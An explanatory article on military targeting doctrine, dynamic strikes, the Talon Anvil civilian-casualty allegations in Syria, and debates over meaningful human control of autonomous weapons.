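# Dynamic targeting and distributed human control: how human judgement is spread across military targeting chains

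## How militaries choose and attack targets

When a bomb falls on a building, several people have usually shared in the decision to drop it. Ambassadors or ministers first agreed that the force could attack buildings of that kind. Analysts then worked out what the building was for and what stood next to it, planners picked the bomb, a lawyer reviewed the target, and a commander approved it for attack. An air headquarters assigned the building to a pilot's unit, and the pilot released the bomb. Armed forces call this whole process targeting.

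The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each, given what the operation needs and what the force can do. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for action. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses a wider definition, which covers any area, structure, object, person or group on which a force can create a physical or psychological effect. The United States entered a formal reservation against this definition. Under either definition, calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement. Much targeting involves no violence, since staffs use the same process to plan electronic warfare, cyber operations and messages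 to a population.

NATO and the United States both divide targeting into a six-phase cycle: objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. NATO's 2021 doctrine replaced its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) and kept all six phases, with some changes within them. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same phase names as the 2018 US manual. In practice, staffs run phases at the same time and return to earlier ones. The cycle fits planned attacks best, and unexpected targets go through a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. Neither procedure governs close combat or limits self-defence.

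In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof compared doctrine, which describes how targeting should be done, with what practitioners told her. Then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, she attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military specialists.

### The people involved

The joint force commander runs the campaign and is responsible for its targeting. Component commanders serve under that officer and lead the air, land, maritime and special operations forces.

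Intelligence analysts establish what an object is, what it does for the enemy and who else uses it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, although manuals tend to describe their work as support. Specialists called targeteers use this intelligence to propose targets. They study the adversary's capabilities, work out which targets would best serve the commander's goals and assemble a folder on each one. Weapons planners, or weaponeers, calculate what it would take to produce the wanted effect. Legal advisers review targets against the law and the rules of engagement, which are directives on when and how a military may use force, and advise the commander, who makes the decision.

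The target engagement authority is the person with the power to approve a particular attack. This may be the joint force commander or a subordinate given that power by the commander. When aircraft support troops on the ground, it can be the controller who guides the aircraft. The operator, such as a pilot, releases or activates the weapon.

In a coalition, each NATO member can also appoint a national approval authority, who may veto that country's part in an attack even if the NATO commander has approved it.

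### Political direction and the commander's objectives

At the start of a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member states, sets the political aims, authorises a level of collateral damage and approves "target sets". These are broad categories such as air defence forces, electric power, the petroleum industry and military leadership. NATO's illustrative list of sets for a hostile state also includes the general public and neutral media. Roorda (2015) explains in *NATO's Targeting Process* that such entries can be lawful because planners may choose effects such as "inform" for civilians, but may choose "destroy" or "neutralise" only for military objectives.

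In the first phase, the joint force commander and a planning group translate this direction into measurable objectives, and the component commanders develop their own tasks from them. This work produces the targeting annex to the operation plan, which lists the approved target sets and specifies who may approve which attacks. The annex also sets the standard for positively identifying a target and the method for estimating collateral damage. Much about any later strike is therefore decided before anyone proposes a specific target.

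The annex is less binding when the direction behind it is unclear, and Ekelhof describes political guidance as often very broad and vague. She also cites a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine of operations can lose sight of the objectives and slip into "blind target servicing".

The 2021 NATO text changed this phase only in name, by moving the commander's "intent" to the front of the title.

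### Target development

The second phase narrows a category of targets to particular places, things and people. Ekelhof divides it into five functions (analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation) and cautions that they are hard to separate in practice.

Target analysts first study how an enemy system, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, works as a whole, how its parts depend on each other and where it is vulnerable, because a target may matter mainly for its connection to other targets. Ekelhof gives the hypothetical example of an oil refinery. Bombing it at the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger people living nearby and wreck the plant beyond repair, and the attacker may later have to pay for the rebuilding. Planners might prefer to disable it by non-lethal means, which requires experienced targeteers, someone who knows that refinery in detail and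 experts in non-lethal targeting, who were still rare in NATO when she wrote. By choosing the point to strike and the kind of effect, analysts largely determine the danger to the surrounding population before anyone selects a weapon.

Such analysis can take many months, so it ought to start in peacetime. Ekelhof found that allies are reluctant, for political reasons, to draw up target studies of countries with which they are not in conflict. A senior Pentagon analyst told her that starting only after the Council acts would be far too late in an emergency such as a surprise invasion of the Baltic states. The force might then run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and be left reacting to events.

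NATO has since set up a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England, which prepares target material before any crisis. The 2021 doctrine is inconsistent about how far that preparation may go. One passage delays the most detailed stage of target development until a crisis is declared, while another lists it among the peacetime tasks.

The next step is vetting, in which analysts check that the intelligence is correct and that the target really performs the function they ascribed to it. If months have passed since the first study, vetting should catch a building whose use has changed. NATO removed vetting from the 2021 text because it considers it a national responsibility, although the phrase "vetted target intelligence" remains in the passage on target lists. The new text has a similar check, "quality control", which intelligence staff coordinate at least one command level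 above the joint force. The Joint Targeting School still teaches vetting under its old name. The change seems to be mainly about who does the checking.

The operations staff validate targets. They ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. They also consider political and cultural sensitivity, the likely collateral damage and the consequences of not attacking, and they check that the attack would not interfere with other operations. In NATO, a Target Validation Board makes the decision, chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate and supported by intelligence, operations and legal staff. NATO also calls for a gender adviser to review targets before validation, but the United States has no such role and reserved its position.

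During nomination, the components put validated targets forward for approval. Prioritisation then ranks them against the commander's objectives, because aircraft, munitions and surveillance are always limited. Ekelhof places the final ranked list at the end of this phase. Under the 2021 edition, staff only draft the list during capabilities analysis, and the commander approves it in the next phase.

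### The target lists

Staff keep track of all this through a family of lists.

| List | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Entities still in development, awaiting validation | The Centralised Targeting Capacity in peacetime, the joint force in a crisis |
| Joint target list | Validated targets that await approval for attack or other action | The joint force commander, through the validation board |
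| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on when or how the force may engage them | The joint force commander or a higher authority |
| No-strike list | Objects and entities under the protection of international law or policy | Normally the joint force commander, under a process that NATO's strategic headquarters owns |
| Joint prioritised target list | Approved targets in order of priority | The joint force commander |
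| Prioritised target list | One component's share of the approved targets | The component commander, on allocation from the joint list |

The joint target list, which contains validated targets, is easy to confuse with the joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the component commands to engage the targets on it.

The 2021 definitions do not support Ekelhof's description of the no-strike list as a subset of the joint target list. NATO calls only the restricted list a subset, which makes sense because restricted targets are still valid targets, while a hospital or school on the no-strike list was never one. An entity can lose its protection, for instance if the enemy uses a church exclusively to store weapons. If the Council or NATO's supreme commander put the entity on the list, the force needs approval to remove it before attacking. NATO's text also requires that the original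 protected function has ceased. The United States rejects that wording because, in its view, enemy forces could use it to shield a headquarters by keeping a few wards of a hospital open around it.

### Choosing the weapon and estimating the harm

Capabilities analysis, the third phase, matches means to targets. It contains two calculations that, according to Ekelhof, people often mix up.

Weaponeering is the process of determining the type and quantity of weapon needed to produce the intended effect. The weaponeer considers which aircraft, missile or non-lethal tool would work, whether the force has enough of it, and what could replace it. The weaponeer then makes a recommendation to the commander, sometimes with precautions.

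Collateral damage estimation forecasts the unintended harm to civilians and civilian objects. Certified analysts examine the target's location and anything non-military nearby, then model how the harm varies with the weapon, method and time of attack. This calculation and weaponeering affect each other, because a smaller bomb may lower the estimated harm but also fail to destroy the target. Software has long helped with both. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool for weaponeering and DCiDE for collateral damage estimation.

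NATO has no estimation method of its own. It uses the American one and often depends on member states for technical data about their weapons. The 2021 doctrine cites revision C of the American instruction, but the Joint Targeting School now lists revision E. A strike on a chemical plant needs specialist modelling that ordinary analysts cannot do, and there is no agreed method for estimating psychological effects or effects in computer networks. NATO insists that the estimate aids the commander's judgement and does not replace it, and a low figure does not settle whether an attack is lawful.

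The phase ends with a target nomination list and the draft of the joint prioritised list.

### The commander's decision

In the fourth phase, the draft goes to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, which includes representatives of the components and the contributing nations. The chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. Even if the expected collateral damage is within the authorised level, the commander must judge whether it would be excessive for that target. If the expected damage exceeds the commander's authority, the case goes to the supreme commander or the Council.

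This process produces the approved joint prioritised list and separate lists for each component. A component does not necessarily attack the targets it nominated. The American sequence differs slightly. The air operations centre usually drafts the ranked list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then builds the air attack plan from it.

Roorda adds two observations about this phase that the manuals leave out. Under doctrine, staff choose a target and then a weapon for it, but when weapons are scarce they often choose targets to suit the weapons available. Commanders also vary the restrictions they pass down according to how much they trust a unit. For much the same task, they may set lenient limits for a unit they think can comply with the law by its own judgement, and strict limits for another.

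### Execution and assessment

In the fifth phase, the work moves to the component headquarters and the units. The component issues its orders (for the air force, an air tasking order), and the unit then repeats the first four phases in finer detail. Planners refine the target, study the daily movements of civilians around it, choose the hour and direction of attack, and consider how fragments will spread. A commander at this level approves a particular weapon against a particular target. The mission follows the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, to which NATO now adds "exploit".

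No weapon is fired before this phase, which is why, as Ekelhof observes, arguments about autonomous weapons concentrate on it. Many questions have been settled by the time the operator becomes involved, but the operator still has a decision to make. NATO's doctrine calls for an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. It makes individuals at every level responsible for complying with the law.

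In the last phase, staff assess the results. Intelligence personnel lead the assessment of damage to the target, operations staff examine how well the munitions worked, and certified analysts record the actual collateral damage. Based on these findings, they advise the commander to attack again, try something else or take the target off the list. They also report back to the people who set the objectives. Since 2018 the American manual has called this phase "combat assessment".

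Physical damage is easier to assess after an attack than its wider effects. Ekelhof imagines an airfield being attacked as part of an effort to show a population that its regime cannot protect it. Analysts can count the wrecked aircraft, but they may not see a change in public attitude until people act on it. Civilian harm can also go unnoticed, particularly after air strikes, because a reliable count may require people on the ground. An error in the pre-attack estimate of that harm can then go uncorrected in the next round of targeting.

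### The legal rules in outline

The law of armed conflict constrains violent action in every phase, chiefly through the following rules.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if it may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

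The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan, approve or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Software can enter this process in two quite different places. Under the definition Roorda uses, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some defensive systems already work this way in their automatic modes. Ekelhof names the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome, which can all detect, track and shoot at incoming threats by themselves. She leaves them out of her analysis because self-defence does not go through the targeting cycle's elaborate planning.

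A decision-support system is software that gathers, filters or ranks information, or recommends a course of action, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The weaponeering and collateral damage programs are simple examples. Decision support can shape any phase of targeting, including the months of analysis that determine what the commander sees, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets during execution. This is part of the reason Ekelhof argues for examining control across the whole process and not only at the weapon.

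Whether a machine meets Roorda's definition of an autonomous weapon can depend on how its users set it up. Ekelhof mentions experimental unmanned combat aircraft that can reportedly identify a threat and then send the data to a human operator, who verifies it and approves or refuses the attack. Such an aircraft does not meet the definition with that approval step, but would meet it if its users removed the step.

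## Dynamic targeting and how it differs from deliberate targeting

Deliberate targeting follows a schedule. An air force sets it in the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets for one day. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing each order, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and they have about five orders in progress at once. If analysts find and develop a target early enough, it goes into an order. Dynamic targeting is used to attack targets that miss the order, either because nobody expected them or because staff knew of them but did not locate or select them in time. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) puts the lead time for an American deliberate strike at up to ten days, and typically at least 24 hours, whereas a dynamic strike can take minutes.

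The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targets into four kinds. Scheduled targets have a set time of attack. On-call targets have a planned attack but no set time, because the force is waiting for them to appear. Unscheduled targets are already on the joint or restricted target list, but staff did not nominate them, ranked them too low, or did not expect to reach them in the current cycle. Unanticipated targets are not on any list. Deliberate targeting produces the scheduled and on-call targets, and dynamic targeting deals with the unscheduled and unanticipated ones. A dynamic strike may therefore hit a building that analysts have studied for months, if the target was unscheduled rather than unanticipated.

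Deliberate and dynamic targeting can each apply to fixed or mobile targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older edition of its doctrine, calls it a mistake to associate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, while a fixed building may become a target only when a particular person walks into it.

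On-call targets involve both kinds of targeting, since staff plan the attack deliberately and crews usually carry it out by the dynamic procedure. An American operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in 2003 worked in much the same way, according to an account the Joint Chiefs of Staff retell from an army magazine. The task force first tracked its target until analysts could see a pattern, and told local civilians in radio broadcasts to avoid activity in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff then used imagery to assess the likely collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. By the military's own assessment, the attack killed eight enemy personnel.

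### Time-sensitive targets, close support and self-defence

Three other terms overlap with dynamic targeting. A time-sensitive target is one so important or so threatening, such as a mobile ballistic missile launcher, that the joint force commander (JFC) will divert aircraft from other work to attack it. Only that commander can give a target this status, normally well before anyone locates it. Crews usually attack such targets dynamically, but the label refers to the target's priority. The U.S. Air Force admits that the name causes confusion, because commanders also apply it to important targets that don't need to be attacked quickly, such as an enemy headquarters. The Air Force has introduced the term "JFC critical target" for these.

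Close air support is an air attack on enemy forces near friendly troops. Much of it is dynamic in practice because troops seldom know days ahead where they will meet the enemy, although planners can schedule aircraft to be on call.

Self-defence is a separate basis for using force. Lawfare explains that American standing rules of engagement let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and that the joint targeting manual does not explicitly cover such strikes. Troops in immediate danger can call for a bomb without going through even the shortened dynamic procedure. However, officials in Iraq who spoke to Stars and Stripes (2021) also used "dynamic" for strikes ordered to defend ground troops or quickly repel a developing threat, and said that less stringent procedures applied to these strikes.

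### The six steps

Crews carry out a dynamic strike in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof uses an F-16 attack on a military compound to show that planned missions go through the same steps. In planned missions, however, the steps mostly confirm earlier decisions.

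Dynamic targeting uses the approved target sets, rules of engagement, target lists and limits on who may approve what from the earlier phases of the targeting cycle. Before its first step, the commander also sets priorities and an acceptable level of risk for dynamic strikes. Planners mark areas where targets are likely to appear and put armed aircraft, tankers and surveillance on call. The US Air Force treats this preparation as necessary for doing dynamic targeting correctly.

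Finding a target starts when drone crews, pilots, radar operators or special forces detect something suspicious in the areas they have been told to watch. Intelligence and operations staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, then judge whether it meets the commander's criteria. They may pursue it, keep looking, discard it, enter it on the no-strike list or, if it can wait, pass it to deliberate targeting.

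In the fix step, staff must establish what the object is, where it is to the accuracy the weapon requires, and how long it will remain open to attack. To do this, analysts combine reports from several sensors, and operations staff may reassign surveillance aircraft from other tasks. Positive identification is part of this step. In a reservation to NATO doctrine, Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting always requires forces to obtain positive identification during execution. In a planned attack, identification can rely on earlier work.

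Sensor crews track the target by watching it continuously until the attack has had its effect. This step cannot be shortened much. If the crews lose the target, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again. They can also play a recording backwards to see where a vehicle came from, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan to trace attackers to their bases.

The target step is usually the longest. Operations staff must do in minutes what validation and coordination boards do over days for a planned target. They validate the target, check it against the no-strike and restricted lists, choose a weapon and an aircraft, estimate the collateral damage, and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Whoever holds the authority then approves or refuses the strike. Staff save time mainly by doing these tasks in parallel and by starting them while the fix is still under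 way.

The component headquarters sends the engagement order to the operator, who must receive and understand it. The people involved must confirm that the target is hostile and keep watching for changes that could alter the decision. Assessment begins with a quick check of whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. This check is normally not enough to justify a second attack, except after a confirmed miss. Fuller assessment follows later.

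One armed drone can do almost all of this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the find and fix steps may happen nearly at once, and approval may follow a "much abbreviated" process. They still apply the standards for target intelligence but accept less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. According to Lawfare, military lawyers cannot always take part in the decision on a particular dynamic strike, and the manual then requires only their general input on how commanders approve such strikes.

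According to the U.S. Air Force, staff acting in haste may give less thought to the fuse setting and the direction of attack, and the nearest aircraft may be carrying the wrong bomb. Either can raise the risk to civilians. Outsiders cannot easily tell how little observation or evidence is enough in practice, because the detailed American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted.

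### A constructed example: the truck on the road

The following case is invented, including its times and rules. The joint force commander has declared missile launchers time-sensitive targets. The chief of combat operations at the air operations centre may approve an attack if staff expect no civilian harm. Otherwise, the decision goes to the joint force commander.

| Minute | What happens | Who holds which information |
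|---|---|---|
| 0 | A drone crew sees a long covered truck leave a wood that analysts had marked as a likely launch site. | The crew has live video. Nobody knows what the truck is carrying. |
| 3 | Analysts match the truck's shape to a known launcher and link it to a military radio signal. | The analysts have the intercept. The crew knows only that this may be a launcher. |
| 6 | Staff accept the identification and work out that the truck will enter a town at minute 22. | The operations staff know the deadline. The pilot of the nearest jet does not yet know there is a target. |
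| 9 | The truck goes under a bridge among other lorries, and the crew loses it for 40 seconds. | Only the crew knows how sure it is that it has picked up the same truck. |
| 11 | Analysts repeat the identification. Meanwhile, staff check the lists, the rules and the likely harm. | The staff find a clinic on the no-strike list beside the junction before the town. The crew has not heard of it. |
| 15 | The chief of combat operations approves an attack on the open road before the junction. | The chief has a summary of the evidence, which may leave out the crew's doubt at minute 9. |
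| 16 | The pilot receives the order. | The pilot has a position, a description and a line not to cross, but no account of the intelligence. |
| 18 | A minibus closes up behind the truck, and the drone crew calls a halt. | The crew can see the minibus. The pilot, above cloud, cannot. |
| 20 | The minibus turns off. The crew reports a clear road, and the pilot releases the bomb. | The pilot relies on the crew for the road and on the staff for the target. |
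| 21 | The truck burns. | The crew can report a hit. Nobody can yet say whether there was a missile aboard. |

No one in this example ever has all the information. The doubt at minute 9 matters most, because the strike depends on it and only two or three people know about it. If they mention it, the analysts look harder. Otherwise, everyone later in the chain works from an identification that may apply to a different lorry.

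The pilot's ignorance is realistic. Ekelhof writes in the ICRC post that crews on dynamic missions may take off with only the coordinates of an area, and then receive only the information they need to attack effectively. They may not learn what type of target they are attacking or why it matters.

If the minibus had stayed where it was, the decision would have moved to the joint force commander with about three minutes left. That would probably have ruled out an attack on the road. Staff could still have followed the truck and planned to strike it when it stopped somewhere with fewer people around.

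### Who may approve the strike

For a planned mission, the joint force commander approves the target in advance, and the authority to engage it then normally passes to the operator. A pilot on a dynamic mission often has less freedom and may need clearance from a controller or headquarters, because nobody approved the target before take-off. The U.S. Air Force wants the authority to engage to go to whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the crew. The air commander may delegate it to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of combat operations, and may sometimes pass it to the aircrew with conditions for releasing a weapon.

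A higher collateral damage estimate, by contrast, brings stricter precautions and eventually requires approval from a more senior commander under the American method, as Lawfare describes it. Lawfare says the system is designed to limit the risk of collateral damage to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent where critical infrastructure is at stake, but the exact approval criteria are classified. If the estimate exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the Joint Chiefs of Staff send the case to the Secretary of Defense or the President. According to Ekelhof, a pilot may strike without seeking approval in flight if the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low.

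These limits also depend on the kind of war and can change during it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a commander to accept more risk to civilians for a quick strike on weapons of mass destruction in a major war than in a limited operation. During the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the authority to approve strikes moved down the ranks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the task force, passed it to the one-star generals who oversaw the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later his successor, Stephen Townsend, gave it to colonels in those cells, which provided enough approving officers to cover every hour of the day.

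A strike cell is an operations room that brings together live video, intelligence, communications with aircraft and someone who can approve an attack. In the Fresh Air radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the air war, described how a cell was supposed to work. It had to watch a target for a set time, look for civilians and confirm enemy activity. A target engagement authority, perhaps with a lawyer in the next seat, then decided whether to strike. The process could take weeks or a few minutes.

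Few of the people involved in a strike need to be in the same place. Philipps studied Talon Anvil, a secret cell of about 20 people, mostly from the US Army's Delta Force, which worked in Iraq and later in Syria. Its staff watched video from up to a dozen drones. The crews flying the drones might be in Nevada and the analysts reading the video in California, while the headquarters that coordinated all the aircraft was in Qatar. According to The Week, the authority to order a strike belonged to someone below officer rank, the highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force operator on duty.

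### Self-defence as a way round the process

Talon Anvil's members grew impatient with a target engagement authority who too often said no or told them to wait. Philipps's sources told him that the cell therefore began to call the vast majority of its strikes self-defence, which removed the need for the usual checks. It applied the label to strikes on fighters behind the front line, and even on people with only a tenuous link to Islamic State's supplies. Stars and Stripes reported that officials also told the *Times* the cell used the label when targets were far from the fighting.

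The rule is hard to do without, because soldiers under fire cannot wait for a lawyer and a collateral damage estimate. The right also covers allies in danger. But the people asking for the strike are usually the ones who judge whether there is a threat. If they stretch "hostile intent" to cover a man who might supply fighters next week, they in effect give themselves the authority to engage.

One strike shows how little the other participants could do about it. Before dawn one day in March 2017, Talon Anvil told a team flying a drone over the Syrian village of Karama that it wanted to use every weapon on board, and pointed out a building it believed to be an Islamic State command centre. The team saw nobody moving, picked up no enemy radios or phones, and was inclined to wait a few hours. Talon Anvil ordered it to drop a 500-pound bomb immediately. Women and children then stumbled out of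 the wreckage. The team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported this, but US Central Command later told the *Times* that no such strike had happened. In the Fresh Air interview, Philipps did not say which label the cell had used for Karama, so the strike is better evidence that the cell overrode doubts than of how it used the self-defence label.

Some pilots also refused to drop weapons, and analysts half a world away argued with the cell by secure telephone. They could slow a strike or decline to take part, but Talon Anvil still made the decision. Its operators rotated out after about three months, and people who worked with them noticed that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived.

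This evidence has weaknesses because it comes largely from unnamed officials, four of whom had direct contact with the cell, and the records are classified. Other current and former officials called the deaths collateral damage, according to The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians*. Still, the accounts come from people in different jobs and places, and some had complained inside the military before they went to the press.

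If the accounts are right, tightening the dynamic procedure would have done little, because the cell was not using it. Lawfare reaches much the same conclusion and proposes audits after strikes to deter people from bypassing the process. An audit would at least check the claim of self-defence against the video. Other critics want to reform the whole targeting process.

### How many strikes are dynamic?

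In the clearest published statement, US Air Force major Chance Smith writes that most strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq went against dynamic targets (*The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, 2025). A 25-person dynamic targeting cell developed more than 3,000 targets in three weeks and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack. But Smith gives no percentage, and he contrasts dynamic targets with "fixed facilities", the confusion the Air Force warns against.

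For Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, Smith reports only that strikes on time-sensitive targets became a standard feature of air campaigns. For Libya in 2011, the U.S. Air Force reprints Major General Margaret Woodward's statement that the Air Force Targeting Center, which supported the campaign from outside the theatre, developed about 75 per cent of her targets and 90 per cent of her weaponeering solutions. These figures show that much of the preparation was done far from the fighting, but they do not measure how many strikes were dynamic.

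The numbers for Syria are harder still to interpret. The United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019. Philipps estimated that Talon Anvil launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes, but added that nobody outside had an exact figure. The New York Times itself wrote more cautiously of "a significant portion" of the air war in Syria. Even an exact count would show only which cell ordered the strikes, not whether it used the dynamic procedure, the deliberate one or neither.

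Front-line support clearly took up much of the effort. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), a RAND study, separates a "close fight" in support of ground forces from a "deep fight" of deliberate targeting, which included the group's oil and finances. In the most intense months of the battle for the Syrian town of Kobani, nearly 40 per cent of all coalition air strikes fell there, according to RAND. Many of those strikes were probably dynamic, but the figure counts strikes by location and doesn't separate dynamic from deliberate ones.

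### Do dynamic strikes harm more civilians?

There are good reasons to expect dynamic strikes to harm more civilians than planned ones, since staff have less time to learn who lives nearby and may have to use whatever weapon is already in the air. Smith links the compressed timelines of dynamic targeting to higher-than-expected civilian casualties early in the Afghan war. However, he is summarising another historian and doesn't compare dynamic strikes with planned ones in the same campaign.

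Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian casualties who helped write a 2018 review for the US Department of Defense, found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year that Talon Anvil operated. It reached about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan, which Lewis thought was far higher than he could explain. However, he compared countries rather than kinds of strike, and the war in Syria included battles for towns and cities, where more civilians are in the way. The underlying data are also classified. His finding is consistent with the allegations against Talon Anvil, but it doesn't show how much haste or the self-defence label contributed.

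Dynamic strikes also have an advantage over planned ones, because a crew watching a target live can see a family arrive and hold fire, whereas a planner's information about a building may be days old. When Islamic State fighters left the Syrian town of Manbij in 2016, they took civilians with them, and the coalition, under strict rules of engagement, let scores of fighters and vehicles escape rather than rush to attack (The Washington Times, 2016).

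A single disaster, such as the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 that killed ten members of one family, cannot show which procedure is more dangerous overall. Investigators would need casualty counts for both kinds of strike in similar places, and a reliable record of which procedure each strike went through. For Syria, that record may be harder to obtain than the counts. If a cell recorded planned attacks on supply lines as self-defence, any comparison based on its labels would attribute the casualties to the wrong procedure.

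## What "meaningful human control" asks for

In both deliberate and dynamic targeting, a person approves the attack. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and diplomats have argued about what people must know and be able to do before an attack with a highly automated weapon counts as under human control. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control".

The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause. In 2013, British ministers promised that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the government should explain what it meant by control, and proposed that states require meaningful human control over every individual attack. The word "meaningful" specifically excludes taking part in an attack without controlling it, as when someone presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target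 but doesn't understand what is there or why the computer picked it.

Article 36 set three conditions for meaningful human control. The operator, "and others responsible for attack planning", must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The mention of planners is easy to miss because the later debate was mostly about the operator.

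The argument for the proposal is that any instruction to a machine has to be general. A commander can set a weapon to attack vehicles of a certain shape, but cannot list in advance everything that would make such an attack wrong, such as a family sheltering behind the vehicle. Somebody who knows the circumstances of the particular attack therefore has to judge it.

### Later versions

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They listed what control depends on:

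- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

The technology matters because even a well-informed operator cannot control a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Roff and Moyes also apply these elements before, during and after a war, so design, testing and training count as well as the launch. They still treat the individual attack as the basic unit. Otherwise a state could call a month of machine attacks across a region a single attack, and one human decision at the start would be enough.

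The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, instead concentrated from 2014 on two "critical functions" of a weapon, selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. On this view, an aircraft that flies itself raises no special problem if a person chooses the target, but a crude gun that fires at whatever crosses its sensor does. An advantage of this test is that nobody needs to decide how intelligent a machine is.

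The United States avoids the word "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the American delegation explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. It used the button case as support, arguing that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends may control its every function and still exercise almost no judgement. This is a sound objection to the word "control", but "appropriate" sets no minimum, and critics can reasonably doubt that anyone would admit to an inappropriate level.

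| Version | Who must have control or judgement | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | The operator and the attack's planners | Each individual attack | At the launch, using information gathered beforehand |
| Roff and Moyes | Users and commanders, supported by designers and trainers | Each attack, and the technology behind it | Before, during and after a war |
| ICRC's critical functions | The people using the weapon | Selecting and attacking targets | Mainly during use |
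| US directive | Commanders and operators | The use of force | During use, with designs that allow for it |

The choice between weapon, function and attack has practical consequences. Some munitions circle over an area and dive on any radar they detect. A test based on functions treats such a munition as autonomous wherever it flies. A test based on attacks may permit its use for ten minutes over open sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, but forbid its use for a day over a port.

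### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked what makes any of these arrangements count as control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

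The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If those reasons or facts call for different behaviour, the system should behave differently. The "system" can include the people and procedures around a machine.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause. The same person must also be able to see that others may justly hold them to account for the outcome.

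Suppose an officer wants to use the radar-hunting munition to destroy air-defence radars, but not if that means hitting a crowded hospital. The enemy then parks a radar in a hospital courtyard. The officer's reasons now count against an attack, but the munition detects the same signal as before and dives, so the tracking condition is not met. The officer could meet the condition without changing the munition, by sending it only to a stretch of desert that surveillance crews have found empty and are still watching, and by setting it to expire before anyone could drive in. People and machine together would then respond to the danger to civilians, which the munition cannot do alone.

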